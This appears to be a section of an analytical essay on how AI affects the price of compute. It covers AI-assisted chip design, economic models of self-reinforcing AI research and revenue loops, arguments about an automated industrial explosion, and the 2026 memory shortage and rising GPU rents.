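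Google used 10 AlphaChip layouts in the TPU v5e, 15 in the v5p and 25 in Trillium, and it is unlikely to put bad layouts into a multibillion-dollar product just to defend a paper. In a blind internal test in 2020, AlphaChip beat two commercial tools, although licensing terms prevent Google from publishing the comparison. AlphaChip is probably useful to a company with Google's data, engineers and chips. But the independent results suggest that a company without AlphaChip would lose little by buying an ordinary layout tool, so AlphaChip alone has probably had little effect on the price of compute.

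### Agents that write and check logic

Language models suit the earlier stages better, because logic and its tests are code. An agent can write a circuit, simulate it, read the errors and try again, much as a coding agent does with software. It doesn't replace the older design tools. It operates them, and they decide whether the circuit passes. These are some of the gains that Tom's Hardware and ETN's *Cadence tuo tekoälyagentit sirujen suunnitteluun*, an article in the Finnish trade press, report:

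| Company | Claimed gain | Work covered |
|---|---|---|
| Cadence | Over 40 times faster | One verification loop, cut from five weeks to less than a day |
| Altera | About 10 times | Verification effort "in some areas" |
| Tenstorrent | Up to 4 times faster | Formal verification, which checks logic by mathematical proof |
| Synopsys | 2 times, up to 5 in select cases | Everything from specification to verified logic |
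| Fujitsu | 10 to 30 percent | Productivity in writing logic code |

All of these numbers come from the sellers or their customers, and they have different baselines. The largest is for a single loop, and the gain for the whole process from specification to verified logic is much smaller. Gains in layout are harder to find. A layout tool can run for hours or days before an agent learns anything, and the result is usually a trade-off between speed, power and size rather than a pass or fail.

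*PDAGENT-BENCH* (2026), an academic test, had less encouraging results than the advertising. It gave 11 leading models 353 physical design tasks and found that they did much better on understanding concepts than on carrying out the work with real tools.

### Agents that propose architectures

Sankaralingam, a researcher at Nvidia, expects the largest gains to come from architecture. He gives the example of a simple processor with 20 yes-or-no choices and 30 settings with ten possible values each, which allows about 10³⁶ designs. A well-funded team seriously considers 50 to 100 structurally different designs, so he thinks the industry misses good ideas for years. For example, chip companies kept selling one kind of chip for both stages of running a language model: processing the prompt, which takes a lot of calculation, and generating the answer piece by piece, which mainly takes fast memory.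 He says separate designs could deliver 1.8 to 2.5 times the throughput. A gain of that size would be worth far more than any layout improvement in the AlphaChip studies.

He proposes an "idea factory" that would screen 10,000 candidates a week. Language models would discard most of them by reasoning, test about 100 with equations and 20 with purpose-built simulators, and pass one or two on toward production. He claims such systems could cut the architecture stage from ten months or more to a few weeks.

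To test the first step, he took 95 recent research papers and had a model extract the problem from the opening pages of each. A second model, which hadn't seen the published solution, proposed five answers per problem, each in 10 to 20 minutes. A third compared the answers with the full paper. It judged that 232 of the 475 answers matched the published mechanism and that another 239 were different but viable.

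This is good evidence that models can produce plausible ideas, but much weaker evidence that the ideas would work in a chip. A language model judged which ideas were viable, and a paper's opening pages already contain a carefully stated problem, which Sankaralingam himself considers scarcer than solutions. The paper also contains some careless numerical errors, such as giving the success rate as 95 percent when 471 out of 475 is 99 percent. Sankaralingam's prediction that purely human architecture research will be obsolete within two years goes far beyond these results.

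### What has reached hardware

Google has manufactured large numbers of chips with AlphaChip's layouts, but the figures in the *Nature* paper came from design software, before manufacture. A direct test would mean making the same TPU twice, once with AlphaChip's layouts and once with human ones, and no company has much reason to pay for that.

Most of the public evidence for language-model agents stops at an earlier stage. In *Architect in the Loop Agentic Hardware Design and Verification*, Mohammed (2025) used agents to design two small processors, with engineers helping to debug them. He ran one on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits a user can rewire after manufacture. The other got as far as synthesis, the translation of code into logic gates. Each took around a million tokens, the short pieces of text that language models process, so the AI itself cost little.

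More ambitious designs followed in 2026. *CHIA* (2026) cites two papers from the company Verkor, whose agent designed a 1.5-gigahertz processor capable of running Linux and later an AI accelerator in 80 hours. In *The Era of Vibe Tapeout* (2026), general coding agents ran the whole analog circuit design process, changing and checking the design up to hundreds of times while people set the goals and occasionally commented. They used an open 130-nanometer process, far coarser than those used for current AI chips. A buyer of compute would want to see measured speed and cost for a manufactured AI chip designed by agents, and none of this work provides that yet.

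### From faster design to cheaper compute

Suppose each chip generation takes T months and doubles price-performance. Price-performance then grows by a factor of 2^(12/T) each year. Shortening the cycle from 24 to 18 months raises that factor from 1.41 to 1.59. For the builder with $1 million in the earlier example, this would cut the wait from 4.8 years to 4.4.

Agents that speed up a single stage won't shorten the cycle that much. If going from specification to verified logic takes five of the 24 months, doing it instantly would still leave a 19-month cycle. The table assumes that the stages run one after another and that algorithmic efficiency triples every year.

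| Change | Cycle (months) | Yearly gain (h) | Wait (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24 | 1.41 | 4.8 |
| Logic and verification twice as fast | 21.5 | 1.47 | 4.7 |
| Logic and verification take no time | 19 | 1.55 | 4.5 |
| Six months saved across all stages | 18 | 1.59 | 4.4 |
| Same, but only half of the gain speeds up | 18 | 1.50 | 4.6 |

The last row may be more realistic than the one above it, because part of each generation's gain comes from better manufacturing, which faster design doesn't speed up. If manufacturing supplies half of the doubling (on a logarithmic scale) and keeps its old pace, designers who finish early get less improvement per generation. Sankaralingam reports that moving to a new manufacturing process used to take 18 to 24 months and now takes three to four years. The move from 7 to 5 nanometers packed about 1.7 times as many transistors into the same area, and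 the next move packed in less than 1.5 times as many.

AI also helps with manufacturing, though on a smaller scale. Light blurs at the size of a chip's features, so engineers distort the pattern on a mask to print the right shape on the silicon. Synopsys's new agent platform covers mask preparation, among other jobs, and is due for general release by the end of 2026, according to *Synopsys debuts Autopilot platform for developing chips autonomously using AI* (Downing, 2026). Factories also use machine learning to find defects. If that raised the share of working chips from 70 to 80 percent, each good chip would cost 12.5 percent less to make. These savings are limited because the share can't exceed 100 percent.

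Packaging and memory can also limit the performance and supply of a well-designed chip. An AI chip needs stacks of fast memory beside the processor, but few factories can assemble the two, and the memory can be scarce and expensive. If a chip spends half its time waiting for memory, doubling its calculating speed makes the whole job only 1.33 times as fast. Testing adds delay because an error found only in the finished silicon can require new masks and another manufacturing run. Better verification would save time by preventing some of these repeat runs. A fully automated factory might remove more of these delays, but a design agent can't do so by itself.

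### Who gains from cheaper design

Cheaper design helps most when a company makes few chips. The cost per chip is m + D/N, where m is the cost of making one, D the cost of the design and N the number made. Suppose the design costs $300 million and each chip costs $5,000 to make. A company that makes a million chips pays $5,300 for each, and halving the design cost saves it less than 3 percent. A company that makes 20,000 pays $20,000 for each, and halving the design cost saves it 37.5 percent. With cheaper design, more cloud companies and AI developers could afford their own chips, as Google and Amazon already do, and buyers would have more alternatives to Nvidia.

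Smaller groups might eventually join them. *NL2GDS* (2026) describes a system that turns a plain-language request into a chip layout using open-source tools. But a layout for an old process won't give anyone a competitive AI chip. The newest processes require confidential data from the manufacturer, expensive masks and a place in the production queue. The largest companies would also keep some advantage in design. Sankaralingam argues that anyone can copy an architectural idea, and that the lasting advantage is performance data from thousands of deployed chips, which newcomers lack.

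All of these designers would depend on the same few factories. TSMC in Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, and the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the lithography machines that the newest processes need. If AI doubles the number of good designs but not the number of wafers, more companies will compete for the same production. Manufacturers could then raise prices and take some of the savings from cheaper design, and a newcomer with an excellent chip might be unable to get it made in quantity.

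## A model of AI research, revenue and chip supply feeding one another

Faster kernels and quicker chip design each improve one step in building AI. They would matter far more if the gains compounded. A better model could find better training methods, which would produce a still better model, whose revenue would pay for more chips. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) model these loops mathematically. They derive the point at which AI progress would keep speeding up by itself, and roughly estimate whether AI has reached it.

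A feedback loop can exist without causing an intelligence explosion. Better chips already power better chip design tools, as *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) points out. Even fully automated research might not cause one, because automated researchers could slow down if each discovery makes the next one harder to find. The mathematician I. J. Good was more confident, writing in 1965 that an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines and that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow.

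### Research that builds on earlier research

The simplest version of the model comes from the economist Charles Jones. Let A be algorithmic efficiency, Ȧ the amount by which it rises each year, and L the number of researchers. Then

Ȧ = L^λ × A^(1−β).

The exponent λ measures how much additional researchers help. The exponent 1−β measures how past discoveries affect new ones. It is the elasticity ε(Ȧ, A), the percentage change in Ȧ caused by a 1 percent increase in A.

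Progress accelerates only if the growth rate, Ȧ/A, rises as A rises. Suppose the elasticity ε(Ȧ, A) is 0.3 and the number of researchers stays the same. When A has doubled, the yearly addition to A is 2^0.3, or 1.23, times as large, but A is twice as large, so the growth rate has fallen by 38 percent. With an elasticity of exactly 1, the growth rate would stay constant, and above 1 it would rise. In industries from farming to semiconductors, the elasticity is well below 1, so steady progress has required more and more researchers. Studies of software and AI algorithms suggest the same.

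### AI that speeds up research

Now let C be the capability of AI models. It depends on A and on training compute, T, which stays fixed for the moment. If more capable models also speed up research, a rise in A helps twice, and the condition for self-sustaining acceleration becomes

ε(Ȧ, A) + ε(Ȧ, C) × ε(C, A) > 1.

Cunningham and colleagues call the product the core feedback loop. If 1 percent more efficiency raises capability by 0.6 percent, and 1 percent more capability speeds up research by 0.5 percent, the loop contributes 0.3. Past discoveries contribute another 0.3, for a total of 0.6. Doubling A would now reduce the growth rate by 24 percent rather than 38, so AI would soften the slowdown but not reverse it.

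A loop below the threshold can still make a large difference, as long as something outside the loop keeps driving growth. If the number of researchers grows steadily, these values imply that efficiency eventually grows 1.75 times as fast as it would without AI's help.

### Where the loop can stall

The elasticities can change. If AI can run experiments but can't tell which ones are worth running, human judgment will limit research. If it can do both, the limit may be the chips for running experiments, and doubling the number of AI researchers might mostly leave more experiments waiting for chips. Epoch AI estimates that about 90 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments, and only 10 percent to final training runs.

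Data could be another limit. Better filtering of training text is probably a one-time gain. But AI could also help build the practice tasks that developers use after pre-training, and those may be easier to produce in quantity.

Training compute matters too if, as Gundlach and colleagues found, new methods work best in large runs. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example, in which C equals T multiplied by the smaller of A and T. Once A has caught up with T, better algorithms don't increase C until training compute grows. But new methods may have worked best in large runs partly because researchers expected runs to grow every year and looked for methods that suited larger ones. With a fixed amount of compute, they might look for and find different methods.

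Some improvements also have a limit. If a kernel already uses 50 percent of a chip's capacity, AI can make it at most twice as fast. Gains are also limited when AI improves only some steps of a process, which is why AlphaEvolve's faster kernel cut Gemini's training time by only 1 percent. In that case, AI would speed up growth only temporarily, unless it also learned to improve the other steps. These temporary speedups seem most likely in work that is easy to check, such as tuning code, and less likely in the search for new architectures.

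METR found some evidence of this when it had AI agents speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model, and compared their results with what human contributors achieve for the same money. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress roughly stopped after a few thousand dollars per run. Human contributors cost about $2,500 for each 1 percent of speed-up, but their returns diminished much less as spending rose. The agents' results come from a single run on one small model, so they are weak evidence of how later agents would do at a frontier developer.

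### The 15 percent threshold

To apply the model to real data, Cunningham and colleagues combine human researchers, AI researchers and experimental compute into a single quantity, R, for research effort. The condition for acceleration then becomes

[ε(Ȧ, R) / (1 − ε(Ȧ, A))] × ε(R, C) × ε(C, A) > 1.

The term in square brackets is the return to research. When growth is steady, it equals the growth rate of A divided by the growth rate of R. Ho and colleagues estimate that efficiency triples every year, and the number of staff and chips has also roughly tripled each year, so the return is about 1.

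The paper measures capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. Models trained with ten times as much compute score about 15 points higher. If a gain in algorithmic efficiency raises the score as much as an equal percentage increase in compute, a 1 percent gain adds about 0.065 points. For the loop to sustain itself, that increase in the score must raise research effort by 1 percent, or about 15 percent per point.

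One point is the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 made its research 15 percent more productive.

The actual gain per point has probably been smaller than 15 percent. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. By spring 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated that AI had made them about four times as productive, which is about 9 percent per point, compounded over 16 points. At 15 percent per point, they would have become more than nine times as productive.

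Cunningham and colleagues conclude that AI progress is not yet self-sustaining, but the feedback loop seems to be getting stronger. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the one from GPT-1 to GPT-2. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. The share must have been at most 1 percent at the start, so the growth is less dramatic than it sounds, but companies don't usually use so much more compute on something that doesn't help.

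### How much the estimate can bear

The 9 percent is probably too high as an average. It is based on employees' beliefs about their own productivity and on the assumption that the whole research effort, which also includes experiments, gains as much as they do. Under Greenblatt's rule of thumb that progress rises with labor to the power 0.55, even a true fourfold gain in staff productivity would give only 5 percent per point.

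But an average over all 16 points can obscure a recent rise in the rate. If a true fourfold gain in research effort had come entirely from the last eight points, the rate over those eight would be 19 percent per point, already above the threshold.

The threshold is no more certain, because it depends on how fast algorithmic efficiency grows, and published estimates of that rate differ widely. The table assumes that research effort triples each year and varies only the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency.

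| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Return to research | Research gain needed per ECI point |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times (pre-training, small scale) | 0.37 | 42% |
| 2.5 times (pre-training, frontier scale) | 0.83 | 18% |
| 3 times (the paper's choice) | 1 | 15% |
| 10 times (a guess covering all stages) | 2.1 | 7% |

In the last row, a gain of 9 percent per point would be enough for self-sustaining acceleration. So the conclusion that AI hasn't reached that stage depends on choosing 3 rather than 10, and the evidence doesn't show which is closer to the true value.

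Another way to estimate the effect of capability on research is to assume that the effective number of AI researchers is K × C^γ, where K is the compute that runs them and γ measures how well quality makes up for quantity. Then ε(R, C) equals γ multiplied by the share of research spending that goes to K. Older data put γ between 0.15 and 0.3. Even at 0.3, companies would have to spend half of their research budgets on running AI researchers to reach the threshold. No company publishes this share, but Cunningham and colleagues think it is still low compared with the shares spent on staff and experiments, which makes the threshold look further away by this method.

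This formula also lets enough weak researchers replace a brilliant one. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) criticizes that assumption in the standard model of automated research. The assumption implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led OpenAI's work on the first GPT models. The paper instead separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, from efficiency, the amount of research it produces per unit of compute on those tasks. Cheaper copies of a model would then add little if none of them could do the remaining tasks.

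For now, the calibration is useful mainly for showing which numbers matter, and better data would improve it more than a better formula would. Frontier developers could publish how they divide their research budgets, how much compute they use for training, and how much faster research goes with a new model than with the previous one. A randomized trial would be the most reliable way to measure that speedup.

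### Revenue that buys more compute

So far the amount of compute has stayed fixed. In practice, better models earn money or attract investors, and developers spend the proceeds on chips and data. Let Y be revenue, D data, E experimental compute, and K, as before, the compute that runs AI researchers. Cunningham and colleagues assume that each 1 percent rise in revenue raises the yearly additions to compute and data by 1 percent. The condition for self-sustaining acceleration then has three parts, one for each channel:

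- Better AI speeds up research: ε(Ȧ, C) × ε(C, A) / (1 − ε(Ȧ, A))
- Revenue buys training compute and data: ε(Y, C) × [ε(C, T) + ε(C, D)]
- Revenue buys compute for research: ε(C, A) × ε(Y, C) × [ε(Ȧ, E) + ε(Ȧ, K)] / (1 − ε(Ȧ, A))

If they add up to more than 1, progress accelerates. The paper doesn't estimate all of these elasticities, so the values below are only illustrative. They use a different scale for capability from the ECI calibration.

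| Effect of a 1 percent rise | Symbol | Illustrative value |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency on further efficiency gains | ε(Ȧ, A) | 0.3 |
| Capability on efficiency gains | ε(Ȧ, C) | 0.5 |
| Efficiency on capability | ε(C, A) | 0.6 |
| Training compute on capability | ε(C, T) | 0.6 |
| Data on capability | ε(C, D) | 0.2 |
| Capability on revenue | ε(Y, C) | 0.5 |
| Research compute on efficiency gains | ε(Ȧ, E) + ε(Ȧ, K) | 0.6 |

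The research channel contributes 0.43 (0.5 × 0.6 / 0.7). Revenue spent on training compute and data adds 0.40 (0.5 × 0.8), and revenue spent on research compute adds 0.26 (0.6 × 0.5 × 0.6 / 0.7). The total is 1.09, just enough for self-sustaining acceleration, although no channel would be enough by itself.

If local opposition blocked new data centers and developers could collect no more data, both revenue channels would close and the total would fall to 0.43. Much smaller changes could also make the loop fail. If 1 percent more capability raised revenue by 0.4 percent instead of 0.5, the total would be 0.95. If chips became so scarce that 1 percent more revenue bought only 0.5 percent more compute and data, the total would be 0.76.

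The effect of chip scarcity depends on whether Y stands for the revenue of one company or the output of the whole economy. A single company can buy more chips without much effect on their price, but when every company tries to, the price rises and part of the additional revenue goes to chip suppliers instead of buying more compute.

It's also unclear how much improvements in AI capability raise economic output. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine out of ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years, and on average they expected it to raise productivity by 1.4 percent over the next three. AI developers' revenue has grown much faster, but investors have financed most of their spending, so the revenue channels may currently depend more on expectations than on sales.

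AI could speed up its own development without becoming much more useful elsewhere, because training code is easier to test than much ordinary work. Cunningham and colleagues therefore distinguish narrow capabilities, which help with AI research, from broad ones, which raise economic output. If only narrow capabilities improved faster, AI research could speed up while the revenue channels stayed weak.

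Which channel is strongest matters to a later builder because research methods can spread, while revenue stays with the company that earns it. Acceleration through the revenue channels would therefore leave a builder with a fixed budget further behind.

### Better chips and more of them

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) developed the general theory behind the three-channel condition. In its model, progress in one sector makes research in other sectors more productive, and higher output funds further research. Growth becomes explosive if these effects together outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas.

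In a simplified example with two sectors, suppose a 1 percent improvement in software speeds up software research by 0.7 percent and hardware research by 0.4 percent, while a 1 percent improvement in hardware speeds up hardware research by 0.7 percent and software research by 0.4 percent. Growth in either sector alone would slow down. But when both improve by 1 percent, research in each speeds up by 1.1 percent, and growth accelerates.

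In Davidson and colleagues' simulation, fully automating software research and automating just 5 percent of research elsewhere leads to a singularity within six years, meaning that the equations reach infinite output at a finite date. Real output can't be infinite, so the result is better read as extremely fast growth until something outside the model stops it. The 5 percent is a modest assumption, but full automation of software research is a demanding one. By Anthropic's own index, none of its work was at that level in August 2026. The simulation doesn't conflict with Cunningham and colleagues' doubts about the present, because it starts from a degree of automation that nobody has reached.

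*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, a paper from the research group Forethought, describes three feedback loops. AI can write better algorithms (software), design better chips (chip technology) or help build the factories that make them (chip production). The paper estimates that software could raise effective compute (compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) by about 13 orders of magnitude before reaching physical limits, and that chip technology could add about 6 more. With chip production included, the estimated total is 20 to 30 orders of magnitude.

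These limits are so distant that they are little help in predicting the next few decades. If efficiency kept tripling every year, 13 orders of magnitude would take about 27 years. The more relevant claim is that chip production could keep progress going if software stalled. Forethought thinks acceleration is more likely than not with software alone, and very likely eventually with all three loops. The hardware loops would start more slowly because they require building factories.

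### How fast automated factories could grow

Davidson and MacAskill argue in *When will AI transform the physical world?* that the physical feedback loop is stronger than the software one. One reason to expect this is that software research slows down if ideas become harder to find, while a factory can build another factory without a new idea. Trammell and Korinek's review of the economics of full automation is compatible with this view. They find that automating all production would raise growth dramatically even without automated research, but that automating research alone might not.

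Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, tries to measure the speed. He assumes that AI can do all the cognitive work people do at a competitive cost, and can therefore also control robots, but he assumes no other new technology. A $30,000 robot that works around the clock in place of $30-an-hour labor would pay for itself in six weeks.

Binder starts from the US government's input-output tables, which show what each of 402 industries buys from the others. His longer series, *The AI Industrial Explosion*, adds how much equipment each industry needs and how fast it wears out. He uses these figures to calculate the fastest rate at which all the industries together, including robots and power plants, could reproduce themselves. Today people consume about four-fifths of what the economy produces because more factories would be useless without more workers, a limit that robots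 would remove.

| Assumptions | Time for output to double |
|---|---|
| Production methods of 2017, all output reinvested | About 1 year |
| The same, with construction delays | Well under 2 years |
| Half of output reinvested | 20 months |
| No fossil fuels, at today's costs | Closer to 2 years than 1 |
| Better production methods | 4 to 8 months |

Others have suggested even faster growth. The economist Robin Hanson argued in *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion* that factories can already double their capital within weeks or months, so an economy that made its own workers might double every month or so. Davidson and MacAskill discuss a case for doubling every week, but only much later, using machines that build things atom by atom.

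The stock of AI chips already grows faster than the economy Binder describes would. It doubles about every seven months because AI is taking a larger share of what existing factories and power plants can supply. This can continue only until that share becomes very large. Automated industry would increase the total supply, which would matter most after the current boom had reached the limits of existing capacity.

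### Objections to the industrial explosion

Most economists expect far less from AI, at most a few percentage points of additional growth. Binder replies that one widely cited forecast, of about 1 percent more output over a decade, assumes that AI stays roughly as capable as it was in 2023. This objection is fair, but his own calculation goes to the opposite extreme by assuming that AI can do everything.

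Any tasks that remained impossible to automate could become the bottleneck. Binder answers that if people were still needed for one task in 20, workers from the other 19 could move to it, and output could grow 20-fold before labor ran short. This argument works better for warehouse jobs than for chipmaking, because few people can tune a lithography machine and a displaced truck driver can't quickly learn to do it. Input-output tables don't measure this expertise, since they only show what a chip factory buys.

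New chip manufacturing processes could also be slow to develop because they require slow or expensive experiments, while copying an existing process does not. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI would speed up research less in fields that need such experiments than in mathematics or computer science.

Raw materials seem a weaker objection. Mining makes up only about 1 percent of output, so its costs could rise a lot without stopping growth. A reader of Binder's series pointed out that extracting today's supply of gold and silver from ordinary rock would cost more than the whole economy produces. Electronics makers would look for substitutes long before that, but the example shows that an average across all of mining can hide one scarce input.

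Some critics think such estimates are too low. Readers of *The Industrial Explosion*, an earlier essay, questioned its use of the reproduction speed of living things as an upper limit for robots, arguing that evolution did not select for the fastest possible design. David Manheim argued that if the best human workers are many times better than average, AI that directed everyone else could raise output by more than the essay allowed, even before robots took over.

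Binder expects regulation to delay an industrial explosion but not prevent it, because some country would allow the robots and become rich. This is plausible for ordinary factories but less convincing for advanced chips, because a country that allows the robots still can't make those chips without lithography machines from ASML.

### Scarcity before abundance

Today's economy couldn't switch to this kind of growth at once. It makes plenty of consumer goods but, as Binder explains in his series, too little machinery and raw metal. In his simulation of the transition, electricity generation takes about four years to double, and then two more to double again. Robot production goes from almost nothing to tens of millions of units within a few years.

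Hardware prices would rise before they fell, because investors would outbid other buyers for machinery and construction workers, and chip factories would compete for both with robot factories and power plants. The builder with $1 million in the earlier example, who would otherwise wait 4.8 years, could face higher prices for most of that time. Meanwhile, a company or country that started early would build its own capacity. If output doubled every year, a two-year head start would mean four times the production.

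## AI demand and the price of chips: the memory shortage of 2026

In Binder's simulation, hardware prices rise before they fall because investors outbid everyone else for machinery. Something similar happened to computer memory in 2026, although robots played no part. Cloud companies wanted far more memory for AI than factories could add, and the average price more than quadrupled in a year. Renting an AI chip also became more expensive. AI demand therefore temporarily worsened price-performance, the term h in the formula, for anyone hoping to build AI later on a small budget.

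### Why AI memory competes with ordinary memory

DRAM is the working memory in nearly every computer and phone. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of stacks of DRAM chips beside the processor, with so many connections that the processor can read a lot of data at once. AI chips need it because they have to reread a language model's parameters at each step of generating text.

HBM and the ordinary memory in laptops are made in the same kind of factory, so a wafer used for one can't be used for the other. HBM also takes up more wafer area per gigabyte. If it takes up about three times as much, a maker that moves 10 percent of its wafers from ordinary memory to HBM produces almost 7 percent less memory in total.

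AI also increases demand for ordinary memory. AI agents rely on general-purpose servers, and cloud companies have ordered more standard memory modules for these servers, according to *集邦：AI Server增量需求支撐第4季記憶體合約價漲勢 DRAM季增10-15%*, an article on the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網 about research by the market analysts TrendForce. Agents also retrieve and store large amounts of data, so TrendForce expects demand for data-center flash drives to grow by more than 80 percent in 2026.

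Makers can switch production from one kind of memory to another fairly quickly, but this gives some buyers more memory and leaves others with less. Adding capacity takes much longer. Epoch AI estimates that new chip factories take four or five years, and limited packaging and testing capacity also restricts the supply of server memory.

### What happened to memory prices

TrendForce tracks contract prices, which large buyers negotiate with memory makers. The table shows the change in these prices from the previous quarter, as reported in Evertiq's *DRAM and NAND Flash prices to surge in Q1 2026* (2026) and *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens* (2026).

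| Quarter | Ordinary DRAM | Flash storage |
|---|---|---|
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | +45–50% | +33–38% |
| First quarter of 2026 (forecast) | +55–60% | +33–38% |
| Fourth quarter of 2026 (forecast) | +10–15% | +15–20% |

If the forecast for early 2026 was right, ordinary DRAM became about 2.3 times as expensive in six months. Prices kept rising after that. TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets* reports an estimate by Counterpoint, another research firm, that DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 369 percent higher than a year earlier, although shipments grew only about 4 percent. That means revenue per unit shipped rose about 4.5-fold. Part of that increase may come from a shift toward expensive products such as HBM. If it was all a rise in price, the elasticity of supply was about 0.03, which means manufacturers shipped very little extra memory within a year despite much higher prices.

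TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) predicts that memory will make up 47 percent of the big cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68 percent in 2027, while their total spending rises by 98 percent and then another 50 percent. If total spending in 2025 was 100, memory would account for 93 of 198 in 2026 and 202 of 297 in 2027, and spending on everything else would fall from 105 to 95. That fall is hard to believe, because memory is useless without processors and buildings. The forecast may overstate what buyers will pay, but it shows how a shortage of one component can use up money that would otherwise have bought more compute.

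### Who was priced out

The buyers who lost out were mostly consumer electronics companies. In January, TrendForce expected contract prices for laptop drives to rise by more than 40 percent in one quarter, even as demand fell, because drive manufacturers were moving production to more profitable data-center drives. Some PC companies had to buy memory from resellers at higher prices.

By the end of the year, smartphone production was shrinking and PC brands were putting smaller drives into their mainstream models. Companies that make televisions, set-top boxes and wearables have even thinner margins and couldn't afford to bid more for memory. PC companies kept buying DRAM because they expected 2027 to be worse. 聯合新聞網 reports that the supply of PC memory may shrink that year.

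The smaller price rises at the end of 2026 don't necessarily mean that the shortage was easing. Long-term contracts limit the price of almost half of the memory customers buy, according to MegaObzor's *Samsung сохранила лидерство на рынке памяти*, and PC and phone makers were getting close to the most they could pay. Industry sources cited in Han's (2026) *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%* expect supply from the leading makers to shrink by 30 to 50 percent for two to three quarters, and the gap between supply and demand to widen in 2027. A fall that large would be odd when total shipments had just grown slightly, so the figure may refer to the supply left for buyers without long-term contracts.

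### The price of a chip-hour

An AI chip normally becomes cheaper to rent as it ages, because newer chips do more for the money. In 2026 rents rose instead.

| Source of the price | Period | H100 | H200 | B200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silicon Data | January to August | Just under $2 to nearly $3 an hour | – | Just under $5 to $5.50–5.80 |
| Ornn Data | January to October | +35% | +160% | +120% |
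| Nebius, a cloud company | Increase on October 1 | $3.85 to $4.50 | $4.50 to $5.40 | $7.15 to $8.50 |

The Silicon Data figures come from 世界新聞網's *算力仍缺、Nvidia舊款GPU 租賃價不降反升*, the Ornn figures from Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*, and the Nebius prices from Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices*. Silicon Data and Ornn both show rents rising, but by different amounts. Silicon Data's figures show the B200's rent up by less than a fifth by August, while Ornn's show it more than doubling by October. The later date may explain some of the difference, and the two firms may be tracking different kinds of rental. Ornn's data show even the six-year-old A100 renting for more than it did in January. Rising rent for an old chip is better evidence of scarcity than a high price for a new one, which may simply be worth more.

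Shanghai Metals Market's *H100 in the Yangtze River Delta breaks 87,000* reports that the highest monthly rent for a server of H100s reached 87,000 yuan in September. One customer had offered 100,000 yuan a month per server for a three-month rental and still found nothing available. But rents for the H800, a version of the same chip for the Chinese market, kept falling.

Customers who signed fixed-price contracts in earlier years pay less than today's rents until those contracts run out. Newcomers pay today's rents, so a shortage gives established buyers a temporary advantage even if their technology is no better.

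### Tokens and completed tasks

A more expensive chip doesn't have to make AI more expensive to use. Leaving aside the seller's profit, the cost of a token is the price of a chip-hour divided by the number of tokens the chip produces in that hour. The cost of a task is the cost of a token multiplied by the number of tokens the task needs. These are illustrative numbers:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
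| Price of a chip-hour | $2 | $3 |
| Tokens per hour, at the same quality | 1 million | 3 million |
| Price of a million tokens | $2 | $1 |
| A task that needs 100,000 tokens | $0.20 | $0.10 |
| A harder task that needs 1 million tokens | Not yet possible | $1 |

The chip costs 50 percent more, but the same work costs half as much because the model has become more efficient. A customer who moves on to the harder task still spends five times as much as before.

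*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) combined about 21,000 list prices with benchmark scores to estimate how the price of a token at fixed quality changed from month to month. That price fell by about 40 percent a year between January 2025 and July 2026, with a 95 percent interval of 10 to 59 percent. The average list price rose slightly, so the whole decline came from better models selling at similar prices. Half of the decline came in two months, when cheap models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano entered the data.

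The estimated price didn't fall from January to July 2026. Chip rents were rising in those months, which may explain this, but the uncertainty is large and a lull in cheap new models would have had the same effect on the estimate. Zhu also found signs that six of the benchmarks may have leaked into training data. Without those six, his estimates of the price decline drop to around 30 percent a year, and most of the intervals include no decline.

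Tasks have become cheaper much faster when the required score is held constant. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost fell 5- to 10-fold a year. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman 2026) puts the fall at 13-fold a year since 2023, based on the cheapest way to reach a given score on each of five benchmarks. For example, in January 2025 OpenAI's o3 cost about 30 cents a question to score 75 percent on a difficult science test, according to *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye 2026). Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna achieved the same score for 0.04 cents a question.

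That pace may not last. Yeniçağ's *Yapay zekada benzeri görülmemiş ucuzlama rallisi* reports that the decline in Roodman's data slowed from 66 percent a quarter at first to 32 percent after two years. At the slower rate, costs still fall more than fourfold a year.

The 40 percent and 13-fold figures differ mostly because the two researchers measured different things. Zhu followed list prices across the whole market, while Roodman followed the cheapest option, which many customers don't use. Zhu also tried to measure the price of a completed task but couldn't tell whether it had risen or fallen. His data on tokens per task came from a single summer and covered only 14 of the 87 models on Roodman's cost frontier, so his result doesn't contradict Roodman's.

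The cost of running the best available model on a benchmark has risen 3- to 18-fold a year. Gundlach and colleagues explain that if inference becomes 10 times cheaper but raising the score by 1 percent takes 100 times as much inference, the new record costs 10 times as much as the previous one. Epoch AI similarly notes that harder tasks often require agents to take more steps.

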